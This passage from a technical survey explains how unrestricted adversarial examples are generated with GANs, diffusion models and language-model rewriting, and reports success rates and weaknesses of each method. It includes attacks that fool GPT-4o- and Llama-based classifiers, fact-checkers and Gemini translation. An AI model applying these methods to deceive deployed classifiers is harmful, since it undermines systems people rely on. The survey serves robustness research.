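| Averaged word vectors | 62.04% | 0.12 | 15% |
| LSTM | 69.60% | 0.14 | 18% |
| TreeLSTM | 89.04% | 0.26 | 66% |

Over 1,260 test sentences, the order is the same as for digits. The distances cannot be compared with those for digits, because they come from a different generator with a different latent space.

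One premise was "The man wearing blue jean shorts is grilling", and the original hypothesis, that the man is walking his dog, contradicts it. Changing the hypothesis to "The person is walking a dog" made the LSTM wrongly predict "entailment". Other changed predictions are correct. For example, given a premise about a man walking among large trees, the hypothesis "The man is lost in the woods" is neutral. The search changed it to "The man is lost in a bed", and the TreeLSTM's prediction changed to "contradiction", which most people would also choose. A changed sentence may need a new label, so some of the distances in the table probably measure how far the search went to reach a correct prediction rather than an error.

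### Dropped verbs in translation

A translation system does not return a class, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the classifier with a probing function, a yes-or-no test of the translation. They ran the search on Google Translate, from English to German, as of 15 October 2017.

One test checked whether the German translation contained the word "stehen" (stand). The search found "A man and woman stand on the bench", which was translated correctly. A second test looked for English sentences with two verbs whose German translations kept only one. The translation of "People sitting in a living room eating" combined the word for eating and "living room" into one noun. "She is cooking dressed for a wedding" was translated to mean that she is cooking for a wedding.

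Zhao and colleagues concluded from such cases that Google Translate often dropped English words ending in "-ing" when they described a second action. This finding is more useful than a single wrong label because others can test more sentences of the same kind. But some of the generated English was strange, such as "A man is laughing walking down the ground", and a human translator might have dropped a verb there too.

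### Language models as the generator

Recent methods have a large language model rewrite the text, without using a latent vector. *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts* (Zouhar, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MT-breaker, which works roughly as a person looking for faults would. A translation system translates a text, then a language model reads both versions and changes the source to make it harder to translate. After ten rounds of this, a separate model estimates the quality of every translation, and the method keeps the source text whose translation has the lowest estimated quality.

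Zouhar and colleagues started from 100 English texts and tested four systems, including Google Translate and two Gemini models, in five target languages. On a scale from 0 to 100, a language model's average rating of the translations fell from 89.8 to 67.5, while the rated naturalness of the English fell from 92.9 to 82.7. Without a starting text, the method lowered translation quality to 45.4, but it also lowered naturalness to 29.8. The starting text thus helps keep the search near ordinary language, as the generator did for Zhao and colleagues.

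Part of the difficulty was specific to the system under attack, since texts written against Google Translate lowered its score from 85.6 to 67.0 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's only from 89.2 to 82.2. The meaning of the source text could change, as when "Another one has been found!" became "Another rabbit hole of lies was found!" This is not a problem in translation, because the quality model compares the translation with the new source and doesn't rely on a label from the original text.

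Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, trained a language model to rewrite a text so that it is harder to translate, on the first attempt. During training, the model produces several rewrites of each text, and the higher-scoring ones are made more likely. The score is a weighted sum of five rewards: difficulty (weight 1.0), similar meaning (0.8), two measures of grammar (0.5 and 0.2) and similar length (0.4). The difficulty reward is five times the drop in estimated translation quality, limited to between −2 and 2. For example, a drop from 0.63 to 0.48 gives a reward of 0.75.

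Those are also the average qualities of the original texts and the finished rewrites. Without this training, the same model scored 0.64 when asked to make the texts harder, so the instruction alone had no effect. Human evaluators found the rewrites moderately less natural, with little change in grammar.

The reward for meaning is +0.5 if a similarity score is at least 0.70, and −0.5 otherwise. Zogaj and colleagues first tried a reward that kept rising with similarity, but the model learned to copy the text almost unchanged. With the weights above, falling below the threshold lowers the total reward by 0.8 points. A further quality drop of 0.16 would offset this, so the model can sacrifice meaning to lower quality. Training for too long also ruined the output. In a late version of the model, the most frequent word pair was "high high", which occurred 1,965 times, so the researchers used an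 earlier version.

Preserving meaning matters much more for classifiers, since the original label has to stay correct. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, found that rewrites by language models often fooled classifiers built on GPT-4o and Llama 3, while an older attack with typos, synonyms and simple paraphrases almost never did. Such success rates can be too high because some rewrites change the correct label. *AtomEval* (2026) re-examined attacks on automated fact-checkers, in which a rewrite should make a false claim pass as true. For example, if a rewrite of the false claim that the film *Reign Over Me* was made in 2010 leaves out the year, a checker is right to accept it, but the usual success rate still counts this as a successful attack. *AtomEval* reports that this can inflate the figures substantially. Some researchers use human judges instead. For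 *Q-FAKER* (2025), which generates sentences without querying the victim model, four people judged whether each sentence kept its label and meaning and sounded natural.

### Replacing single words

The older and still common way to attack a text classifier is to swap individual words for similar ones. This resembles a norm-bounded perturbation because the attacker can count the changed words and try to keep the number low. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a group of candidate texts, combines the better ones and makes random changes. On short film reviews, the attack cut one classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8% by changing about 21% of the words, or roughly four in a review of average length.

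The results often read badly. In one review, the attack changed "cascade over the screen" to "cascade over per screen". Other word-swapping methods in the same comparison replaced "tears" with "greed", "powerful" with "short" and "Wednesday" with "Thursday". The comparison with a norm bound fails here because a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a change of 1/255 to one pixel never alters what a photograph shows. Rewriting with a generator tends to produce fluent sentences, but they may no longer mean the same thing as the original.

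*Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) first replaces pieces of words to make a text hard to translate, which leaves odd combinations. It then replaces more pieces to restore fluency by making the text more predictable to a language model. The final texts were fluent and grammatical but still harder to translate than the originals.

### Generating new images of a chosen class

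Song and colleagues do not edit an existing image. They use a GAN whose generator g takes a class label as well as a latent vector, so they can ask for a 5 and get a new one each time. This design, called AC-GAN, includes an auxiliary classifier c, which learns to recognise the class of both real and generated images during training. To find a 5 that the victim model f reads as a 3, they adjust the latent vector z by gradient descent on the loss

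L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the second and third terms. The three terms are:

- *Fooling the victim*: L₀ = −log f(3 | g(z, 5)). This is large while the victim model gives "3" a low probability. At a probability of 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.99 it is 0.01.
- *Staying near the start*: L₁ = (1/m) Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0). Here z⁰ is the random vector from which the search began, and m is how many numbers it contains. Each number may move by ε for free. With ε = 0.1, a number that moves from 0.40 to 0.65 adds 0.15/m.
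- *Keeping the class*: L₂ = −log c(5 | g(z, 5)). This is large when the auxiliary classifier no longer sees a 5.

Without L₁, every search for a given class might end at the same image. L₁ keeps each search near its own random starting vector, which gives varied results. L₂ is meant to stop the generator from producing an actual 3. It can do so only if the auxiliary classifier and the victim make different mistakes, which Song and colleagues assume without testing. If both misclassified the same images, L₂ would push the search away from the adversarial examples it is meant to find.

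In their MNIST experiments, Song and colleagues set λ₂ to 0, which removes L₂ from the loss. No remaining term tested whether an image still showed the intended digit. That depended on how reliably the generator followed its class input, and staying close to the starting vector helped. Human raters identified the failures afterwards. For photographs of house numbers and faces, λ₂ was 100.

If the victim model has not made the desired mistake after a set number of steps (500 in the main MNIST experiment), the search starts again from a new random vector. It returns an image only when the victim has made that mistake, so the success rates that Song and colleagues report are the share of returned images that people still assigned to the intended class. Unlike the search by Zhao and colleagues, this method needs gradients from the victim model.

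A second version adds a little noise to the generated image:

g(z, y) + ε_attack · tanh(τ)

The search now adjusts both z and τ, which has one entry per pixel. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, τ cannot change any pixel by more than ε_attack. This limit was 0.03 for house numbers and faces and 0.3 for MNIST. The MNIST value is the usual limit for norm-bounded attacks on that dataset, and it allows plainly visible changes.

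This version includes PGD as the special case in which the generator is a list of test images, z is a position in that list, λ₂ is 0, and λ₁ is so large that z cannot move. The search can then change only the noise, as PGD does. Song and colleagues can therefore describe a norm-bounded attack as a search with a generator that can produce only test images.

### Choosing what to change with StyleGAN

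A step in the latent space of an ordinary GAN may change the pose, background and lighting at once. StyleGAN, a later design, separates these to some extent. One network turns the latent vector into style variables, which control the picture at each of 18 layers. Early layers set the overall layout, and late layers set the fine detail. In a model trained on bedrooms, early layers control the camera's viewpoint, middle layers the furniture, and late layers the colours and materials. Each layer also receives random noise, which affects only small details.

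Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, applied repeated fast-gradient-sign steps to these variables instead of to pixels. For the style variables y, each step is

y ← y − ε · sign(∇_y J)

J is the classifier's loss for a wrong class the attacker wants, so lowering J makes the classifier more likely to predict that class. The noise variables follow the same rule with their own step size. Changing only one group of layers restricts the attack to properties such as viewpoint or colour.

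On photographs of scenes, cars and cats, the attack took an average of 3.7 steps when it changed the noise and 6.8 when it changed the style. Making the classifier choose a particular wrong class took an average of 4.5 steps with noise and 9.1 with style. The noise changes were hard to see, while the style changes altered colours and poses and sometimes added or removed objects. Both changed pixel values by a large amount compared with what a norm bound usually allows.

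This gives control over levels of detail rather than single attributes. For example, no variable controls only beards. When Poursaeed and colleagues attacked a classifier that labels faces as male or female, some edits removed a man's beard or made a woman's face look more masculine. People use these features to make the same judgement, so such edits bring a face closer to the point where its correct label is doubtful.

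The method can also edit a real photograph once a search has found style and noise values that make StyleGAN reproduce it. The copies were closest to the originals for faces, which StyleGAN generates best.

Software testers also use the same kind of model. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tested classifiers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of clothing images. They studied truncation, which pulls latent vectors towards the average to make the images more typical. One strategy mixed latent codes and used binary search to find a mixture near the decision boundary. It found more errors than random truncation, and its images were more varied and more often valid.

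### Evolving latent vectors

An attacker who can see the classifier's probabilities but not its gradients can do better than random sampling. In *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025) start with 50 random latent vectors for MNIST and 100 for CIFAR-10. In each of 400 generations, their evolutionary algorithm selects the best-scoring vectors, exchanges parts between them and adds random changes. The generator receives the intended class k as an input, as in the work of Song and colleagues.

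They compared two scores. Let p₁ and p₂ be the highest and second-highest probabilities that the classifier gives, and p_k its probability for the intended class:

- f₁ = 1 − p₁
- f₂ = (1 − |p₁ − p₂|) + (1 − p_k)

The first, f₁, rewards any kind of uncertainty, so it is 0.02 whether the classifier is 98% sure of the right class or 98% sure of a wrong one. The second separates these cases. It gives 0.05 for the confident right answer if the runner-up is at 1%, and 1.02 for the confident wrong answer if the intended class is at 1%.

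Scoring with f₂ instead of f₁ raised the classifiers' error rate from 24% to 35% on the generated MNIST images and from 58% to 75% on the generated CIFAR-10 images. The classifiers made many of the CIFAR-10 errors under f₁ with low confidence. Only 27% of the misclassified airplanes had a wrong class above 50% probability, compared with 74% under f₂. With the same score and number of attempts, the evolutionary algorithm found about 523,000 misclassified digits, while a local search that changed one vector at a time found about 410,000.

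These percentages cover all the images produced during the search, so one weak spot can contribute thousands of near-copies. The digit 3 yielded 108,399 errors under f₂, and the digit 9 only 1,698. Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that people could classify every image correctly, but they describe no human study, and probably nobody looked at all three million images of animals and vehicles. They read the higher rate on CIFAR-10 as a sign that object classifiers are more vulnerable than digit classifiers, but the rate would also be higher if the generator drew trucks less reliably than digits.

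## How do diffusion models generate them?

A GAN generates an image in a single pass, so most attacks that use one work by choosing its latent vector. A diffusion model takes dozens of steps, so an attacker can adjust the unfinished image at each one. The basic method steers the image towards the class it is supposed to show, while using the classifier under attack to steer it towards a wrong label.

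### Guidance

Researchers first developed both kinds of guidance to make diffusion models generate what a user asks for. In classifier guidance, a separate classifier trained on noisy images scores the picture after each denoising step. The sampler, the program that runs these steps, then changes the picture in the direction that most quickly raises the classifier's probability for the wanted class.

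Classifier-free guidance does without the extra classifier. The diffusion model predicts the noise twice, with and without the class name, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

n̂ = n(x_t) + w · (n(x_t, y) − n(x_t))

Here x_t is the picture at step t, y is the wanted class, n is the predicted noise and w is the guidance strength. The steps count down from T (pure noise) to 0 (the finished image). In Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, w is 7.5 by default. If the predicted noise for a pixel is 0.20 without the class name and 0.24 with it, the sampler uses 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.50.

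Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, use classifier-free guidance for the true class and the victim model's gradient for the wrong one. After each ordinary denoising step, their method adds a correction:

x*_{t−1} = x_{t−1} + σ_t² · s · ∇ log p_f(y_a | x_{t−1})

- x_{t−1} is the picture after the ordinary step, already guided towards the true class y.
- x*_{t−1} is the corrected picture, which goes into the next step.
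- y_a is the wrong label that the attacker has chosen, and p_f is the probability that the victim model f gives it.
- ∇ is the gradient with respect to the picture.
- σ_t² is the variance of the random noise that the sampler adds at this step.
- s is the strength of the attack, which Dai and colleagues set to 0.7 for ImageNet.

If σ_t² is 0.01 and the gradient for one pixel is 3, that pixel moves by 0.01 × 0.7 × 3 = 0.021.

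The factor σ_t² comes from Bayes' rule. An ordinary step draws the next picture from a Gaussian with mean m and variance σ_t². The attacker wants only pictures that the victim labels y_a, so the density to sample from is this Gaussian multiplied by p_f(y_a | x). Near m, log p_f is roughly a straight line with slope g. For a single pixel, the exponent of the product is then

−(x − m)²/2σ_t² + g(x − m) = −(x − m − σ_t²g)²/2σ_t² + constant

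This is the same Gaussian with its mean moved by σ_t²g. The sampling process therefore allows for the correction, at least while the linear approximation is good. Dai and colleagues contrast this with attacks on GANs, where the search pushes latent vectors into regions the generator was not trained on.

Their method also changes the starting noise. After generating an image, it computes the victim's gradient on that image, adds a multiple of the gradient to the noise and generates again. For ImageNet, it repeats this five times. More rounds fooled the victim more often but lowered image quality, and a very large s produced unrealistic pictures. Guidance in the early steps had little effect, because an ordinary classifier cannot recognise anything in a picture that is still mostly noise.

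Against ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 99.8% of the ImageNet attacks succeeded. The loss in image quality is harder to judge. The Fréchet inception distance to real images rose about 31%, from 12.3 to 16.2. The attack of Song and colleagues, run on a larger GAN, raised its generator's distance by about the same proportion, from 19.3 to 25.4. The inception score, another measure of quality, fell 10% with the diffusion method and 48% with the GAN attack. But this score is computed from a classifier's predictions, and Dai and colleagues found that it drops when adversarial examples also fool that classifier. The diffusion images are better in absolute terms, largely because the diffusion model was better to begin with.

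### The hidden perturbation

Collins and colleagues found a more basic problem when they generated images with and without the victim classifier's gradient and compared each pair. The two images were almost identical, and their difference looked like a norm-bounded perturbation. The guidance had only added faint noise to an ordinary image. An example that seems to show a natural weakness of the classifier may therefore reveal only its known weakness to small perturbations.

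Collins and colleagues hypothesize that this happens because of how the classifier was trained. Standard classifier guidance uses a classifier trained on noisy images, which makes it less sensitive to small changes. A victim model has usually been trained only on clean images. In their account, the diffusion model pulls the picture towards realistic images, while the victim's gradient pulls it towards the nearest region with the wrong label. For an ordinary classifier, that region often consists of norm-bounded adversarial examples very close to the realistic image. Sampling can end there, producing a realistic image that gets the wrong label but shows nothing from the wrong class.

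A second test supports this. They cropped and rotated finished images and removed their colour, then averaged ResNet-50's predictions over the altered copies. These changes tend to destroy finely tuned noise but leave the picture's content recognisable. The table shows how often each attack still succeeded.

| Attack on ResNet-50 | Original images | Averaged over altered copies |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.4% | 14.5% |
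| AutoAttack | 100% | 79.4% |
| Plain guidance, random wrong class | 99.6% | 35.2% |
| Plain guidance, similar wrong class | 99.9% | 65.8% |
| NatADiff, random wrong class | 96.9% | 85.7% |

When the wrong class was chosen at random, plain guidance lost most of its effect, as PGD did. But the test does not cleanly separate the two kinds of example, because AutoAttack also adds norm-bounded noise and kept most of its effect.

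The comparison of image pairs also has a weakness, because some of the similarity between the paired images may come from the settings used for plain guidance. Collins and colleagues ran it only in the last fifth of the denoising process (t ≤ 200 out of 1,000), when the layout is settled and only details can still change, while their own method starts at t = 700. Their version of plain guidance also seems to leave out the updates to the starting noise, which could change the whole image. They show the differences between the images as pictures but do not report their average size, so it is unclear what share of the images would fit within a usual ε.

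### How NatADiff tries to avoid it

Collins and colleagues based their method, NatADiff, on the observation that misclassified photographs often contain something associated with the wrong class. For example, ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a school bus beside snowbanks as a snowplough, and its gradient was concentrated on the bus and the snow. NatADiff tries to add such features to the images it generates, so that visible content leads the classifier to the wrong class.

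The attacker chooses a true class, say tiger, and a wrong one, say toilet paper. The wrong class can be random, or it can be the class whose name is most similar to the true one according to CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Stable Diffusion 1.5 then starts from random noise and takes 200 steps. A step in the middle of the process works as follows:

1. *Steer towards both classes.* The model predicts the noise without a prompt, with the prompt "tiger", and with the prompt "toilet paper and tiger". Let v₁ be the difference that the first prompt makes to the prediction and v₂ the difference that the second makes. The sampler uses n̂ = n(x_t) + 7.5 · [(1 − μ)v₁ + μv₂]. With μ = 0.2, the prompt for the true class gets 80% of the weight and the prompt with both names gets 20%.
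2. *Estimate the clean image.* The victim has never seen noisy pictures, so the method removes all the predicted noise at once: x̂₀ = (x_t − β_t n̂)/α_t, where α_t is how much of the image remains and β_t how much noise it contains. If α_t is 0.8, β_t is 0.6, a pixel is at 0.70 and its predicted noise is 0.50, the estimate is (0.70 − 0.30)/0.8 = 0.50.
3. *Average over transforms.* The classifier scores several transformed copies of the estimate. The method averages the scores and computes one gradient from the average. Noise that works only in one exact position contributes little to it, while a visible feature keeps its effect.
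4. *Apply the gradient.* The method scales the gradient to length 1, multiplies it by β_t and a strength s, and subtracts it from the predicted noise. The sampler then removes the adjusted noise.
5. *Repeat the step.* Between t = 800 and t = 500, the sampler adds noise back and repeats each step, five times in all. This is called time travel, and it gives the diffusion model a chance to repair a picture that the guidance has damaged.

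If the classifier does not mislabel the finished image, the method increases s and tries again, up to five attempts. Each image takes about 103 seconds, compared with 13.5 for plain guidance and 0.3 for PGD.

### What each part contributes

Collins and colleagues removed or varied the parts of NatADiff one at a time, mostly with random wrong classes and ResNet-50 as the surrogate model. Their main measure is the average success rate over nine classifiers, including the surrogate.

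Without the transforms, slightly more images fooled ResNet-50 (98.7% instead of 96.9%), but the average fooling rate across all nine classifiers fell from 56.8% to 48.7%. The images looked a little cleaner and contained fewer visible features of the wrong class. This is consistent with the transforms suppressing noise tuned to a single network.

Raising μ from 0 to 0.5 steadily increased average success from 52.1% to 69.5% and also improved the inception score. But at high values, some images showed both objects, and others showed only the wrong one, which still counts as fooling the classifier. A clear picture of the wrong object can also get a good inception score, so neither measure reveals the problem. Collins and colleagues chose μ = 0.2 after looking through the images, and noted that the best value differs between pairs of classes.

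At that setting, most of the improvement came from changes other than steering towards both classes, although that steering is central to the method. The average success rate was 39.0% for plain guidance. The other changes, which include the transforms, the earlier start and the repeated steps, raised it to 52.1% with μ = 0, and μ = 0.2 added another 4.7 percentage points. Still, Collins and colleagues write that the improved gradient alone did not steer the images towards natural adversarial examples, which the success rate doesn't measure.

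The wording of the two-class prompt had little effect on success. Across eight versions, such as "tiger next to toilet paper", the average success rate ranged from 54.7% to 62.4%, with only 150 images per version. The strength of the classifier's gradient, s, had a much larger effect. Raising s from 20 to 200 increased success against ResNet-50 itself from 38% to 96%, but made the images less varied. The effect of time travel is shown on one picture of a tiger but not measured separately.

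The method worked worst against ViT-H, the largest classifier in the study. When the wrong classes were chosen at random, the images contained obvious artefacts, which Collins and colleagues concede inflated the success rate. There may be few realistic pictures of a tiger that a strong classifier would label as toilet paper, so the search produces damaged ones instead.

Collins and colleagues also plotted ResNet-50's internal features in two dimensions for twelve pairs of classes. The generated images clustered between the real images of the two classes, which the researchers take as evidence that the generated images lie where the classes meet. But the features come from the network that the attack was designed to fool, so the plots show how that network represents the images, not how people see them.

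### Starting from a photograph

The methods above draw a new picture. Others edit a photograph, which gives the search a known label to preserve. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack*, introduced ACA, which works on the starting noise:

1. A captioning model writes a prompt for the photograph.
2. The method inverts the photograph by running Stable Diffusion's 50 denoising steps backwards. Small errors build up along the way, so it also adjusts the numbers that stand for an empty prompt until the forward run reproduces the photograph closely.
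3. It changes the noise in ten small steps to increase the surrogate model's loss. No number in the noise may move by more than 0.1, and a penalty discourages large differences from the original picture.

The third step is close to PGD, with the norm bound on the noise instead of the pixels. This bound limits changes to the pixels less tightly, and in one result the attack changed the colour of the sky and the texture of a hot-air balloon. Reconstructing the photographs without an attack raised the classifiers' average error only from 6.8% to 7.4%, so the inversion does not explain the attack's success.

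Computing the exact gradient requires backpropagating through all 50 denoising steps, which takes too much memory. Chen, Li and colleagues replace this calculation with multiplication by a constant. This assumes that each number in the noise affects only the same position in the finished image. The constant's value doesn't matter because the update uses only the sign of the gradient, as in the fast gradient sign method. Despite this crude approximation, the attack fooled the surrogate model used to create it on roughly 88% to 93% of images. Sometimes the main subject of the picture changed, which they attribute to poor captions.

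DiffAttack, which Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, goes only part of the way back to noise. Early denoising steps set the layout and later ones the details, so starting from a partly noisy picture keeps the layout in place. Going back further gives the attack more room but distorts the picture more. The search then minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

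- *Attack*: this loss falls as the surrogate model becomes less confident in the true class.
- *Transfer*: inside Stable Diffusion, cross-attention maps record how strongly each part of the picture responds to a word in the prompt. The loss is the variance of the map for the object's name, so the search spreads the response evenly instead of leaving it on the object. The idea is that a change that also confuses the diffusion model is more likely to fool unfamiliar classifiers.
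- *Structure*: self-attention maps record which parts of the picture resemble each other. The loss penalises any departure from the maps of the unaltered photograph.

DiffAttack's results are much closer to the original photograph than ACA's. Chen, Chen and colleagues describe the difference from the original as almost indistinguishable, and it consists of broad shapes instead of fine grain. Collins and colleagues therefore group DiffAttack with plain guidance, as methods that add a constrained perturbation to an existing picture. A search through a diffusion model can thus end up very close to the original photograph even without a norm bound on the pixels.

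*Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, by Zhang, Zhang and Wischik, changes the diffusion model itself. The method multiplies two distributions. The one that favours images similar to the original comes from a model fine-tuned on that single photograph, which generates variations of the scene. For digits, the method can instead train a model on rotated, stretched or shifted copies of one digit. By choosing the transformations, the researcher makes explicit which changes he or she thinks preserve the label.

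Sampling resembles AdvDiff's. Each of the T denoising steps applies 1/T of the pull towards the wrong label, using an estimate of the clean image. The main difference is that the fine-tuned diffusion model generates variations of one picture, whereas AdvDiff's can generate any member of the class.

Zhang and colleagues also sampled from only the distribution favouring the wrong label, to see what images a digit classifier would produce without other constraints. An ordinary classifier produced indistinct shapes, while an adversarially trained one produced clear digits of the requested class. This fits the account of Collins and colleagues, in which following an ordinary classifier's gradient need not draw the wrong class. It also means that an attack on an adversarially trained classifier is more likely to change the true label. When Zhang and colleagues attacked with only an l-2 penalty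 to keep the image near the original, the results showed traces of both the original and the requested digit.

### Searching the prompt, and other recent changes

An attacker can search the prompt embedding, the list of numbers into which the model converts the prompt, instead of the noise. A small change to it can produce something that no word exactly describes. For editing photographs, Chen, Li and colleagues leave the embedding alone because it carries the picture's meaning, while Chen, Chen and colleagues tried changing it and found that the results rarely fooled other classifiers.

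Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, describe an attack that can search either the noise or the prompt embedding. They are concerned that keeping the image similar to the photograph conflicts with fooling the classifier. When one loss combines both goals, the search can lower it by making the image less like the photograph. They therefore separate the goals into two stages. The first trains a small set of extra weights on the photograph, so that the diffusion model reproduces it even from slightly disturbed noise. The second then attacks the surrogate model.

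The second stage uses the gradient from the finished image and also corrects individual denoising steps, as AdvDiff does. To avoid changes that fool only the surrogate, this stage mixes the finished image with estimates from earlier steps and averages the gradient over the mixtures. It can use ACA's shortcut or compute the exact gradient by storing some intermediate results and recalculating the rest. The first stage resembles the fine-tuning of Zhang and colleagues, who use the fine-tuned model as a probability distribution to sample from. Jiang and colleagues instead search for one image that raises the surrogate's loss.

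Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, keep AdvDiff's correction and the updates to the starting noise, and add an optional reference photograph. A method called ScoreCAM first finds the parts of the photograph that matter most to the classifier. It masks the image in different ways and records how the score for the true class responds. The result is a map m with values from 0 to 1, and each denoising step blends the two pictures:

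x_{t−1} = (1 − m) · generated picture + m · photograph with matching noise

Where m is 0.9, the result is 90% photograph, so the attack can act mainly on the other areas. *AdvDiffuser* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) had similarly kept the important regions and perturbed the rest. ScoreAdv can also attack systems that compare images, such as face recognition, by aiming for a target picture instead of a wrong label. Huang and Tang report success rates against ResNet-50 of 97.6% for ScoreAdv and 92.1% for AdvDiff, although Dai and colleagues had reported 99.8% for AdvDiff against the same type of network. Such gaps suggest that small differences between these methods may depend on who ran them and with which settings.

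*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) omits the denoising steps. It converts a photograph into the compressed code that Stable Diffusion uses for images, changes that code, and decodes it. It averages over random transformations, as NatADiff does, and penalises large pixel changes. The resulting perturbations are smooth, with less fine grain than those from pixel attacks. The pixel penalty places the method between a latent search and an ordinary norm-bounded attack.

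All these methods need gradients from the victim model or a surrogate. The table lists what else they require. None of the safeguards in its last column involves a person checking the finished image.

| Method | Starting point | Quantity searched | Access needed | What keeps the image plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiff, Dai and colleagues | Random noise and a class | Picture at each step, then the starting noise | Classifier gradients | Small corrections and guidance towards the true class |
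| NatADiff, Collins and colleagues | Random noise and two classes | Picture at each step | Classifier gradients | Mostly true-class guidance, and repeated steps |
| ACA, Chen, Li and colleagues | Photograph | Starting noise | Surrogate gradients and a captioning model | Limit on the noise and a penalty on image difference |
| DiffAttack, Chen, Chen and colleagues | Photograph | Partly noisy picture | Surrogate gradients and the diffusion model's attention maps | Late start and the structure loss |
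| Probabilistic method, Zhang and colleagues | Photograph or digit | Picture at each step | Classifier gradients and a model trained on that image | The model's narrow range of variations |
| Preference alignment, Jiang and colleagues | Photograph | Starting noise or prompt embedding | Surrogate gradients and extra weights trained on that image | Training for resemblance before the attack |
| ScoreAdv, Huang and Tang | Random noise, with an optional photograph | Picture at each step, then the starting noise | Classifier gradients, and its internal activations if there is a photograph | True-class guidance and copied regions |
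| *Latent Transfer Attack* | Photograph | Compressed image code | Surrogate gradients | The decoder and a penalty on pixel changes |

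## Which ordinary changes of scene make a classifier fail?

A diffusion attack returns a picture, and someone still has to work out what in it misled the classifier. A search over written editing instructions also returns a readable description, such as "the same object in fog", which anyone can try on other photographs. This search needs no gradients, because an image editor carries out each instruction and the classifier only scores the result.

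Song, Go and Jung built such a search, Adversarial Scenario Attack, in September 2026. It uses two existing models without further training. Gemma 4 E4B, a language model that also accepts images, writes the instructions, and the image editor FLUX.2 [klein] applies them to the photograph.

### One round of the search

1. *Propose.* Gemma receives the photograph, its correct label and a record of earlier attempts. It writes three instructions: one for the background, one for the weather or atmosphere, and one for the object's material or colour. They should resemble ordinary editing requests, and they may not replace the object or ask for another class.
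2. *Score.* FLUX.2 produces the three edited photographs. The classifier returns its confidence F_c in each class c, and the score is J = max F_c − F_y, where y is the correct label and the maximum is over all other classes. When J is above zero, the classifier is wrong.
3. *Combine.* Starting from the instruction with the highest score, the program adds the others one at a time with "and". It edits the original photograph again each time and keeps an addition only if J rises. The best combination carries over to the next round.
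4. *Verify.* Whenever an edit fools the classifier, Gemma compares it with the original. It checks that the main subject is the same and that the picture is a plausible result of the instruction. If not, it writes a sentence about the problem and the search continues.
5. *Update the record.* In the next round, Gemma writes more specific versions of the best single instruction and avoids what the others had in common.

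Suppose the photograph shows a school bus. After the edit "in thick fog", the classifier gives "school bus" 0.60 and its next choice 0.35, so J is −0.25. J is −0.40 for "on a gravel beach" and −0.55 for "with matt green paint". Combining fog and beach raises J to −0.10, so the program keeps both. Adding the green paint raises J to +0.05, which means the classifier is wrong after five queries, and the picture goes to the verifier.

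### Success rates

Song, Go and Jung attacked 1,000 photographs from ImageNet's classes, using at most 100 queries per photograph. The table compares their success rates with those of the best of four earlier attacks that also query the victim. The mean number of queries covers successful attacks only.

| Classifier | Success | Mean queries | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.1% | 9.1 | 82.6% |
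| ConvNeXt | 87.2% | 13.8 | 49.4% |
| Swin | 89.3% | 12.8 | 23.9% |
| DeiT | 88.0% | 11.7 | 26.6% |
| Vision Mamba | 90.9% | 11.2 | 32.1% |
| MambaVision | 77.9% | 14.5 | 20.9% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained | 95.9% | 7.8 | 44.3% |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 97.7% | 6.1 | 52.8% |

The comparison favours the new attack because it can replace the whole background, while most of the earlier attacks were designed to stay within a norm bound. The new attack is also faster, taking 26 seconds per image compared with 132 to 1,052 seconds for the others.

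To avoid inflating the attack success rate, Song, Go and Jung counted an attack as a failure if the instruction named another ImageNet class and the classifier answered with that class. Such instructions made up between 0.9% and 6.5% of the total.

The finished pictures made against Swin also fooled ten other classifiers, 53% of the time on average. ACA and DiffAttack, which both use a surrogate's gradients, averaged 60% and 55%. ACA changed the photographs much more than the new attack did. Its results scored 0.53 on a similarity measure computed from a neural network's features, where 1 means identical, while the new attack's scored 0.78.

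### Reusing an edit on other photographs

An edit that fools a classifier on one photograph may depend on something particular to that photograph. To test this, Song, Go and Jung applied the successful instructions, unchanged, to other photographs of the same class. They measured the errors of eleven classifiers on 21,500 photographs, 50 from each of 430 classes.

Instructions found by attacking Swin, ConvNeXt and Vision Mamba produced average errors of 43.4%, 43.8% and 41.8%, respectively. The simplest ablation, which drops the three types of edit, the feedback and the combining step, produced errors of 31.1%, 31.3% and 26.7%. Dropping only the combining step produced errors between 35% and 37%. Song, Go and Jung conclude that classifiers have reusable weaknesses to certain natural changes.

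Instructions worked about equally well whichever classifier they came from. Swin got 36.7% of the photographs wrong with instructions found by attacking Swin, and 36.9% with those found by attacking ConvNeXt. Vision Mamba made slightly more errors with ConvNeXt's instructions than with its own. So whatever makes an instruction reusable is not specific to one network. This is consistent with the changes of scene causing the errors, but the same pattern would appear if the edits hid the object, changed its true class, or left traces of the editor that confuse every network.

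The 42% to 44% also seems to include photographs that the classifiers would have misclassified even unedited. Song, Go and Jung count every misclassified picture and give no error rate for the originals. *MambaVision* (2024), which introduced one of the networks, lists ordinary ImageNet accuracy for five of them, allowing a rough comparison. The last two columns use instructions found by attacking ConvNeXt.

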